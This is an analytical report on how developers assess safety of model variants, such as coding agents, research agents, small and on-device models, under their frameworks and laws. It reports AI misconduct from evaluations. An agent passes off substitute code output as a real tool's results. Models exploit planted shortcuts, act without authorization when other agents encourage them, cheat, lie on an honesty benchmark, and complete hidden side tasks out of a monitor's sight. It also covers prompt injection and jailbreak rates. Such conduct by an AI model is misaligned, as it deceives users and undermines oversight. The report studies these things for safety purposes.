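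xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 22.5 percent of the tasks in CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and answered 62.1 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It scored 28.7 percent on virology troubleshooting, above the human expert score of 22.1 percent. xAI ran these tests with the model's safeguards removed and its tools connected. Since Grok 4 did better on every test of dangerous capability, xAI concluded that the coding model did not meaningfully change the overall risk.

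This is a better basis for a low rating than codex-1's SWE-bench score, because xAI measured the dangerous abilities directly. But the model card mentions no expert studies or outside testing, and the comparison with Grok 4 is reassuring only if xAI assessed that model well.

The week before it released Grok Code Fast 1, xAI published a framework that allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half of the time on the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Grok Code Fast 1 was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time. xAI released it anyway, explaining that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

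xAI tested the model because people could use it for conversation, which fits badly with that reason. The reason also understates the danger of dishonesty in a coding agent, which might falsely report that its program works. Gallagher says the risk of losing control is arguably greater in a model that acts through tools. However, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, contends that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI may therefore have broken its own rule without adding much severe risk, but if the test was poor, xAI should have replaced it before the release. xAI's later policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), divides the behaviors it tests into potential for abuse, concerning tendencies and dangerous capabilities, the same groups as in the Grok Code Fast 1 card.

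It is harder to tell who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub fine-tuned an OpenAI model for its coding assistant, Copilot, using 5 percent of the computation that went into training the original model. That would be far below the one-third limit in Microsoft's framework, so Microsoft would have to screen the fine-tuned model only if the law required it. OpenAI's assessment would cover the original model, but OpenAI might know little about the new training data.

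A company that builds a coding tool on another developer's open weights inherits even less. It gets the original model's abilities and trained refusals, but not the developer's monitoring and account controls. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous as a test, which would give such a company some reassurance about that model, but many coding-tool companies have no safety framework that would require them to test a version of any other model.

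### What prompted the full assessments

OpenAI published full capability assessments for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, using both automated tests and outside experts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reran at least the automated biology and cybersecurity evaluations. It ran new cybersecurity tests on GPT-5-Codex but did not publish the scores, and it relied on o3's assessment for codex-1.

The amount of extra training probably does not explain these differences, since OpenAI cites no computation figure as a reason for testing any of the models. New technical features explain part of the pattern. Compaction made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max better at long attacks, so its predecessors' results were no longer a reliable guide. But GPT-5.2-Codex was a coding version of a general model that OpenAI had just assessed, and OpenAI still ran new tests on it in an area where the general model was below High.

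The best explanation is how close the models were to the High threshold for cyber capability. After GPT-5-Codex improved significantly, OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon reach High. From then on, it published new cyber results for each of these coding models. This was sensible, but footnote 6 treats all parent models below High alike, so the practice depends on OpenAI recognizing in time that a threshold is near.

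## Search, research-agent and office-suite versions

A search or office product often differs from its parent model more in its connections to the web, a mailbox, a company's documents or a browser than in its weights. These connections can affect whether the product reaches a capability threshold, because thresholds such as OpenAI's High level in biology describe what people could do with a model's help. A model with web access can look up a detail of a laboratory procedure that it couldn't otherwise provide, and a model that reads fifty papers in one session can combine details that don't appear together in any single paper.

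Other connections have little to do with biology. Access to mail and documents gives a model private information, which an attacker may try to extract by prompt injection. Access to a terminal and a browser lets the model carry out actions it could otherwise only describe, which matters more for cybersecurity. A developer therefore needs to know what a product connects to before deciding which tests to repeat.

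### Deep research

OpenAI's deep research searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. OpenAI made it by training an early version of o3 with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had checkable answers, and a second model graded the others against a list of criteria. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, analyze data in Python and combine information from many websites. It went on sale ten weeks before o3, so OpenAI had no published assessment of o3 to apply to it.

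OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the product's launch on 2 February for Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month for up to 100 queries. OpenAI published no system card with it. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, regretted the lack of even a brief discussion of red teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behavior). The next day, OpenAI added a note saying that it had tested the model and rated it Medium risk, and that it would publish a system card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card on 25 February.

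OpenAI's defense was that the first release was limited. It had also run its dangerous-capability tests before that release, which matters more than when it published the results. A limited release reduces the number of people who might misuse a model, but a biological attack needs only one person, and anyone with $200 could subscribe. OpenAI could have published the ratings with the first release, as it did with the second.

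OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers the four areas the company tracked under the first version of its framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Safety Advisory Group rated the model Medium in all four, the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed a release. It was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

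OpenAI tested the model with and without browsing. Many capture-the-flag challenges have published solutions, and the model sometimes found them online, which can spoil the test. The table gives the share of challenges that the released model solved.

| Level of challenge | No browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, 12 attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, excluding runs that found hints or solutions |
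|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With 12 attempts, browsing seemed to raise the college score by 36 points. Once OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found help, its single-attempt scores with and without browsing differed by less than the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's cyber capabilities. That is probably right for flaws that nobody has written about, but attackers often exploit known flaws with published instructions, and a model that finds and applies those instructions is useful to them. Even with the contaminated runs included, the model stayed below the High threshold.

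Browsing also made little difference on most of the biology tests. It added 4 points on unpublished questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, 3 on a published test of hazardous knowledge, and about 1 on correcting laboratory protocols. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, found that o1 was good at collecting relevant facts, while deep research could connect scattered sources and apply the ideas in a new way. The short test questions could easily miss this difference. None of the 31 scenarios the experts analyzed reached high or critical risk, and the model's ideas were never both novel and feasible.

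OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion risk depended on the product as well as the model. It argued that deep research was too slow, too expensive and too limited in usage for a mass persuasion campaign. Two months later, it released a cheaper version based on o4-mini and gave free users five queries a month. This weakened the argument, but by then OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI changed the product further by letting users connect it to any app, and Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reported that it now ran on GPT-5.2. The original card is therefore a poor guide to the current product, despite the shared name. A model name can also cover different versions in different products. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT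 Work. It gave the August models their own system card and treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity.

### ChatGPT agent and the High rating in biology

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that used websites through a visual browser. It also had a terminal with limited network access and could connect to services such as Google Drive. Its underlying model belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in every tracked area three months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

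OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On OpenAI's tests, the agent looked only slightly better than its predecessors, if at all. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score on correcting laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42 percent.

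SecureBio provided more telling evidence by testing a version of the agent that rarely refused. Its staff found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that benefit little from consulting several sources, and better on tasks that benefit a lot. They chose ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

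Four correct answers out of ten is limited evidence that the agent was better than o3. A model with o3's 15 percent chance on each question would get four or more right about 5 percent of the time. But other observations also suggested an improvement. Two virologists spent about ten hours with the agent and found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, so users needed less skill at breaking a project into parts.

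Some results were less alarming. When the agent failed to run a protein design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Seven other experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. Outside tests of a connected product can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. On two further sets of questions, the agent scored below o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after one short step of reasoning.

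OpenAI's previous models had been close to the threshold, and it based its decision on the reasoning that individually minor improvements can together carry a model across. This is the problem in the hypothetical of ten small updates, and OpenAI dealt with it by measuring the agent against the threshold as well as against o3. A developer that compared the agent only with its parent could reasonably have concluded that it was not much better.

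Product versions usually inherit their risk classification from a flagship model, but OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology before its next flagship, GPT-5. Three weeks later, it treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology too, "similarly to ChatGPT agent".

OpenAI left the agent below High in the other two areas, because it performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and showed no improvement on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the company relied mainly on results without browsing, so that the model couldn't look up solutions. This kept the comparison with o3 fair but removed one of the agent's main tools from the test. A developer could avoid this trade-off by testing the whole product on unpublished challenges.

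After OpenAI rated the agent High, the company's case for releasing it depended on safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed help with research that could be misused. It also used a two-stage monitor like the one it later built for GPT-5.3-Codex. Without the monitor, the model responded safely to 88 percent of prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates. The monitor's first stage, a classifier, caught 96 percent of biology-related content. Its second stage, a reasoning model, caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set.

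If these layers failed independently, about 2.4 percent of such difficult requests would get a harmful answer. The real figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past one layer may well get past the next. OpenAI also banned accounts and paid researchers to report jailbreaks, reasoning that an attacker would need to keep asking for weeks or months and would probably be noticed.

The agent resisted some kinds of instructions from third parties better than the o3 version of Operator did, and others worse. In its visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions 95 percent of the time, up from 89 percent. But it resisted attempts to make it actively send out private data 67 percent of the time, down from 75 percent. It also refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, 89 percent compared with 98 percent. These figures exclude the product's external filters. OpenAI compensated by switching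 off ChatGPT's memory, restricting the terminal's network access and pausing the agent on sensitive websites when the user stopped watching. It said it might revisit several of these limits. Lifting one would change the product's risks without any new training.

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for applying the rating without definitive evidence and for publishing detailed results. The precaution meant that monitors would sometimes block legitimate biology, though OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. This was a reasonable tradeoff for a product so close to the threshold.

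### Gemini in Search and Workspace

Google has used customized Gemini models in Search since May 2024, when it launched AI Overviews in the United States. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above search results. In May 2025, Google moved AI Overviews and AI Mode to a custom version of Gemini 2.5. In Workspace, Google's office suite, Gemini drafts text and answers questions using a person's mail and documents.

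The word "custom" could mean that Google trained the model further, distilled a smaller one, or only added instructions and a connection to its search index. Google's Frontier Safety Framework treats these cases differently. If only the tools are new, the parent model's assessment covers the product as long as the testers anticipated those tools.

An ordinary AI Overview probably adds little to severe risk, because it answers one question from a few pages, and testers can easily anticipate a web search. Deep Search, an AI Mode feature that Google announced in May 2025, is more like the products OpenAI tested. It can run hundreds of searches and combine the results in a cited report. ChatGPT agent outperformed o3 at this kind of work. An assessment of Gemini with a simple search tool might therefore underestimate what Deep Search can do.

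The parent model's card can therefore omit the most useful facts about a Search version. Readers would need to know whether the two models have the same weights, and whether Google ran its biology tests with a comparable research tool. For Workspace, they would also need results from tests of prompt injection through mail and shared files, because outsiders can send users both.

### Bing, Copilot and Microsoft's rules

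Microsoft had to consider product versions earlier than most companies because it built Bing's chatbot on an OpenAI model. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes Microsoft dates to 2021. Their staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

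Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that if a model met certain capability thresholds, the companies would review it before its "first release or downstream deployment". That is a good rule for variants, because putting an existing model into a new product is itself a reason for review, even if the weights have barely changed.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to its first users on 7 February 2023. Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its safety results, Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 customized for search. As with deep research, the public got the customized version before the model it was based on. Some early users received hostile or manipulative replies in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns.

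In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then acknowledged that some tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4. A rule that covers downstream deployment works only if the product group treats a trial with real users as a deployment.

Microsoft's current framework, from February 2026, does not mention the joint board, Bing or Copilot. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the release decision. For adapted versions of another company's models, Microsoft relies on the legal definitions and the one-third limit on fine-tuning.

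The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, was vaguer but possibly broader. It did not define substantial fine-tuning, and it required a screening test for "any model" that Microsoft was optimizing for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. A lightly tuned version of OpenAI's best model might have needed the test. It also required Microsoft to repeat its deeper assessments at least every six months. The current version requires this only after a material change in a deployed model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability.

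Microsoft screens models within the framework's scope every six months for progress from fine-tuning and tools, and in a deeper assessment it may connect a model to the tools that bring out the most ability. But connecting a model to a company's mail and files takes no training computation, so Microsoft could add any number of such connections to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, without getting closer to the one-third limit.

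Copilot still goes through Microsoft's general AI governance program. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. That is about ten product reviews per working day, so a typical review can't resemble the months of expert work in a full capability assessment, though it may be adequate for a feature that summarizes meetings.

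In the same document, Microsoft says that the risks of agents increasingly depend on how a company combines models, tools and permissions, and that evaluating models individually is less effective at catching the resulting problems. This is a good argument against Microsoft's own one-third rule, which is based only on training.

Researcher, the agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how responsibility can be divided. OpenAI trained the deep research model behind it and tested it on the open web. After protective training, hidden instructions in text almost never succeeded in OpenAI's tests, and those in its small set of tests with images succeeded at most 2.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also prevented the model from opening web addresses it had made up, so that attackers couldn't use them to steal data.

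Microsoft then connected the model to a company's files and mail in Researcher. OpenAI's biology results should largely still apply, since office mail rarely contains much about pathogens, but its prompt injection results are weaker evidence about a product that reads messages from strangers alongside confidential documents. Under OpenAI's framework, significant new features can be a reason to reassess a deployment, but Microsoft controls the features in Researcher, and Microsoft's framework doesn't count new connections as fine-tuning.

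## Small and on-device versions

Developers usually release cheaper models alongside a flagship. OpenAI has called them mini, nano, Terra and Luna, Google calls them Flash and Flash-Lite, and Anthropic calls its smallest model Haiku. Companies seldom disclose whether they distilled such a model from the flagship or trained it separately, so it may not strictly be a variant. Either way, a developer that has just assessed its best model has an obvious reason to test a weaker one less, which raises the question of whether the weaker model can inherit the flagship's assessment.

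By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their small models directly and treating them as able to help with biological weapons. Google fully assessed the capabilities of one Flash model and relied on that assessment for the next. Models that run on phones and laptops appear to get less attention under the frameworks, although their developers cannot monitor them or reliably recall them.

### Cheaper models beside a flagship

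| Model | Released | Dangerous-capability tests | Basis for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning version) | August 2025 | Automated tests, including cybersecurity | Own results and the flagship's | Biology safeguards for High; below High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Biology and cybersecurity tests | Own results | High in both areas |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Full assessment, including expert red teaming | Own results | Below every threshold, but at two alert thresholds |
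| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Check for material change, without published scores | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results | Unlikely to reach any threshold |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Automated tests, without the biology tests for Critical | Own results | High in biology and cybersecurity |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Automated tests only in biology | Own results and those of larger models | Above Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, below the higher one |

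OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) focuses on the family's two main models and puts most results for the others in an appendix. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model as High in biology and ran its biology monitors on all traffic to that model and to the mini version. It did not list nano, the smallest version, among the monitored models.

The mini model did better than the flagship on OpenAI's cyber range. Without help, it solved one of the five scenarios, in two of 30 trials, while the flagship solved none. With hints, it was the first OpenAI model to complete an attack on a simulated online retailer. OpenAI thought mini probably did better because it worked at greater length. The results were well short of the High threshold, but a developer that exempted small models from testing would have missed them.

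In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, High in biology and cybersecurity. It described this as the first High rating for smaller and faster members of a model family. Terra, the mid-priced model, scored highest of the three on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, with 84.1 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on Sol and Terra but does not mention them for Luna, the cheapest model.

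A small model can also lack a dangerous ability that the flagship has, as in the GPT-6 family. When OpenAI tested whether the models could write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time, Sol 5.5 percent and Luna never. In Sandbox Bench, which tests whether a model can break through containment software, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets, while Sol and Luna defeated one each. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and separate tests justified rating the two cheaper models lower, at High.

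In biology, OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical capability on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High capability. This is a sensible way to screen models, but it assumes that results on the easier tests predict results on the harder ones. GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that they do so only roughly. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on virology troubleshooting (50.6 percent versus 55.5 percent) and on finding errors in laboratory protocols (45.3 percent versus 48.0 percent), but slightly higher on two of the four tests for Critical capability.

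This is probably because the tests for High mostly measure laboratory troubleshooting, while those for Critical measure biological design. The differences were small, and GPT-6 Sol stayed below every Critical threshold, so skipping the tests on Luna probably added little risk. That risk will grow as scores approach those thresholds.

OpenAI also updates its small models often. Its *Deployment safety* page lists two further documents on GPT-6 Luna from October, one dated 29 October, less than six weeks after the model's release.

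### Google's Flash models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment under version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google also published a separate framework report on Gemini 3.7, as it had for the flagship Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of Google's capability thresholds, but it reached the alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, it gave experts modestly more help than a web search. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both test scenarios, though they had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place.

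A month later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it built on 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers the framework in one paragraph. Google found no meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains in the framework's domains, so it applied 3.7 Flash's results and judged the new model unlikely to reach any threshold. It published no scores for individual domains.

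Google's rule on material change is difficult to apply to this product. Google promoted 3.8 Flash for its advances in software engineering, a skill that carries over to cybersecurity. The parent model had already reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, and a small improvement matters more when the parent is that close to a threshold. Google may have had good evidence that hacking ability had not risen, but readers can't judge this without the two models' cybersecurity scores.

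Other information is scattered across several documents. Readers who want to know how Google evaluated 3.8 Flash for ordinary content safety have to go to the card for 3.7 Flash, which refers to the one for 3.6. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers to the 3.5 card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. The cheaper Flash-Lite line relies on a larger model's documentation, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* referring readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for limitations and evaluation approach. These references avoid repetition when a method hasn't changed, but they make it harder to tell which tests Google ran on a particular model.

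### Haiku and the flagship as a ceiling

Anthropic was already testing Haiku models for severe risks before it rewrote its safety framework in 2026. The *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's potential for misuse in making dangerous weapons, its behavior as an agent, and its tendency to cheat on tests.

Anthropic (2026) tested Haiku 5.5 in biology and chemistry using only automated tests, without experts or human participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. On four tests related to CB-1, it roughly matched or outscored Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5. It has the same weapons safeguards as those two larger models.

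CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold, concerns new weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Haiku 5.5 must be below CB-2 because it was much less capable than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which were all below the threshold. This argument is sound if the larger models are stronger in every relevant skill. Haiku 5.5 did beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long research tasks.

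A developer can use its flagship's results to show that its smaller models are below a threshold only while the flagship is below it too. Once a flagship crosses the threshold, as Astra did in cybersecurity, the developer has to test each smaller model or give it the flagship's rating. Anthropic will no longer be able to rely on its larger models' results for Haiku when one of those models reaches CB-2.

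### Smaller models can behave worse

A model's tendency to misbehave does not consistently rise with its abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model may still act in ways the company did not intend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's alignment risk to be very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, even though Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier.

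OpenAI's tests of the GPT-6 family show that model size can affect some behaviors differently from others. One test used known jailbreaks to ask for high-risk help with biology. Another gave models hard hacking problems with a planted shortcut they were not supposed to use. A third exposed them to a message board where apparent fellow agents encouraged an unauthorized action.

| Model | Resisted the biology jailbreaks | Tried to use the planted shortcut | Took the unauthorized action |
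|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 59.6% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 0% | 0% |

The biology jailbreaks worked on Luna almost ten times as often as on Astra. OpenAI ran this test without its external filters, using prompts from systems designed to defeat earlier models, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Still, a product team could not have relied on Astra's result to judge Luna's resistance. Luna never took the unauthorized action, perhaps partly because it noticed less. It found the message board in 76 percent of runs, while the other models found it in at least 96 percent. The last column counts only runs in which the model found the board.

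The newer small model also did much better than the older flagship on all three tests, so a model's generation can matter more than its size. OpenAI left Luna out of its tests of whether a model can control its visible reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehavior.

Haiku 5.5 gave similarly mixed results. When its reasoning was hidden from a monitor, it completed a secret harmful side task 6 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 5.5. It often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. It also refused harmful computer tasks slightly more often than Opus 5.5. But it was more vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against Opus 5.5. The rate rose to 24.4 percent when Haiku operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic promotes the model for high-volume work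 that includes browser use, where it will read many pages written by strangers.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its tests of AI agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, cheating in 62.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. Definitions of cheating vary, and in its own evaluations UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any run in which a model goes outside a task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid.

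The two Gemini models differ in generation as well as size, so their figures do not establish that small models cheat more. Neon came out two months after 3.8 Flash, and Google may have changed its training in the meantime. xAI's Grok 4.7, which is not labeled as a small version, had the second-worst result, at 50.9 percent. A fair test of size would compare a large and a small model from the same generation.

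The result still shows a limit of inheritance. Google's finding on 3.8 Flash concerned capability thresholds, and a model can stay below all of them while cheating often. In Google's earlier tests, 3.7 Flash could recognize when it was being tested but could not get around its restrictions. Those tests measure whether a model could evade oversight, so they are a poor guide to how often it breaks rules in ordinary work. Google offers 3.8 Flash in its main chatbot, in AI Mode and in Antigravity, its tool for coding agents, so users have good reason to care how often the model breaks rules.

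### Last year's flagship at a lower price

A small model also needs fresh tests because it may be as capable as a flagship from a year or two earlier. In August 2025, GPT-5's main reasoning model correctly answered 41.4 percent of the hard virology troubleshooting questions SecureBio gave it. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model, scored 49.1 percent on OpenAI's version of SecureBio's test. Human virologists averaged about 22 percent. Luna has therefore apparently overtaken a model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology, on a test OpenAI uses for that rating. Different testers ran the two models, so the exact gap is uncertain, and the test covers only one skill.

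The delay can be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model first went through OpenAI's full suite of safety evaluations. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the mid-priced Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

This weakens the case for exempting models based on their position in a product range. A developer could safely skip expert tests on its smallest model one year and find that the next year's version had crossed the threshold, even though each was equally far behind that year's flagship.

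### Phones and laptops

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the developer's servers. When someone uses a hosted model, the developer can filter and monitor their requests and close their account. A model stored on a phone or laptop can answer without an internet connection and without sending the request anywhere. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

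The device can run a filter, but anyone who gets the weights can run the model without it or fine-tune away the model's refusals. Without a filter, a model that refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests still answers the other 10 percent, and the developer can't ban the user after a few attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a person who rephrased a request 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

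The safety case for an on-device model therefore has to depend on what the model can do. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer can't rely on the parent model's safeguards to compensate. This makes capability tests more important for on-device models than for hosted ones, but small on-device models are among the most likely to fall outside developers' safety frameworks.

The first version of Gemini Nano, Google's model for phones, came out in December 2023 in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. Android apps reach it through a system service, so Google can replace the model with an update, and ordinary users never handle the weights. The weights are less exposed than in an open release, but a determined owner may still be able to copy the files from a device. Nano is a distilled model well behind Google's best, so it probably falls into the gap in the framework's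 definition of a frontier model, where Google can check for dangerous capabilities but does not have to.

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, several of which fit on a laptop or phone. When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that thorough tests of more capable models often inform its assessment of less capable ones. But because Gemma 3 had improved in science and mathematics, Google separately tested whether it could help make harmful substances, and found a low level of risk. The results may also be relevant to Gemini Nano, since Google built Gemma 3n, a later version for phones, on the same architecture as the next generation of Nano.

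Gemma also shows how little a developer can do after an open release. In late 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a serious false accusation against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Microsoft's Phi Silica runs on the specialized AI chips in some Windows laptops. It derives from Phi-3.5-mini and has about 3.3 billion weights, which Microsoft compressed to 4 bits each. Microsoft supplies content filters with it and lets app developers train small add-ons that change its behavior. By the usual rule of thumb, training Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, on 3.4 trillion tokens took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations. That is less than 1 percent of the 10^25 operations that Microsoft's framework assumes for a parent model whose training computation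 is unknown. Microsoft would almost certainly not have to screen Phi Silica under that framework.

These exemptions probably do little harm today, because models with only a few billion weights have been far weaker than the flagships that first approached the thresholds. But small models keep improving, and a developer cannot take back a mistaken release. OpenAI took a better approach with gpt-oss-120b by putting it through worst-case training before release. The result for that model is a reasonable ceiling for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

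### Distilling another company's model

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's foundation models on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Apple's AI features will continue to run on its devices and on its own Private Cloud Compute servers. *The Information* reported in March that Apple could distill Gemini into smaller models for its devices.

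No safety framework clearly covers a model that Apple makes in this way. Google's framework covers the Gemini model it supplies, and a version that Google customized for Apple would be subject to the check for material change. But a student model that Apple trained would have new weights and a different developer. Google's definition compares a model with "other Google models", which suggests it covers only Google's models. METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks in December 2025, and Apple was not among them.

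Other frameworks would divide responsibility in much the same way. If Amazon distilled a partner's model, the result would arguably be "developed by Amazon", but Amazon's framework would cover it only if it counted as a frontier model. Microsoft's rule on fine-tuning extends to other companies' models but not to a student model with new weights. DeepSeek made its distilled models by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output. Of the three companies, only Meta was on METR's list, and Meta did not make the distilled models.

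Neither company in such an arrangement has all the information needed for a good assessment. Google knows what it found when it tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities, including any areas where the model came close to a threshold, while Apple knows what it trained the student model on and how far it compressed the result. Apple stored most of the weights of its 2025 on-device model at only 2 bits each, a degree of rounding that could change what the model refuses as well as what it can do. A contract could require Google to share its test results and Apple to test the finished model, but the companies have not published any such term.

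## Modified models in the law of California, New York and the European Union

Until recently, developers' safety frameworks were voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce their risks. None of these laws requires a full capability assessment every time a developer changes a model. How they apply to a variant depends mainly on how much training computation is attributed to it and whether it counts as a new model.

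In a hypothetical example of how the rules work, a developer trains a parent model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^26 operations by the usual rule of thumb. A product group uses another 6 × 10^24 operations, 2 percent of that amount, to train a coding version. The company also distills the parent into a phone model with 3 billion weights, using 10 trillion tokens of text. Training the phone model takes only 1.8 × 10^23 operations, but running the parent over the same text takes 2 × 10^25, more than a hundred times as many.

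### California lets developers define "substantially modified"

SB 53 applies to foundation models, which are broadly trained models adaptable to many tasks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training used "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" arithmetic operations. This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

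The coding version therefore has a total of 3.06 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, however little the product group added. Later training can also bring a model above the threshold. A parent model trained with 9.7 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but reinforcement learning that adds 5 percent brings the total to about 1.02 × 10^26, which makes the resulting model one.

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in 2025, it could call the model "not a frontier model" based on its own understanding of the term. Under SB 53, a developer would have to base that claim on the amount of computation used to develop the model, although outsiders seldom know that figure.

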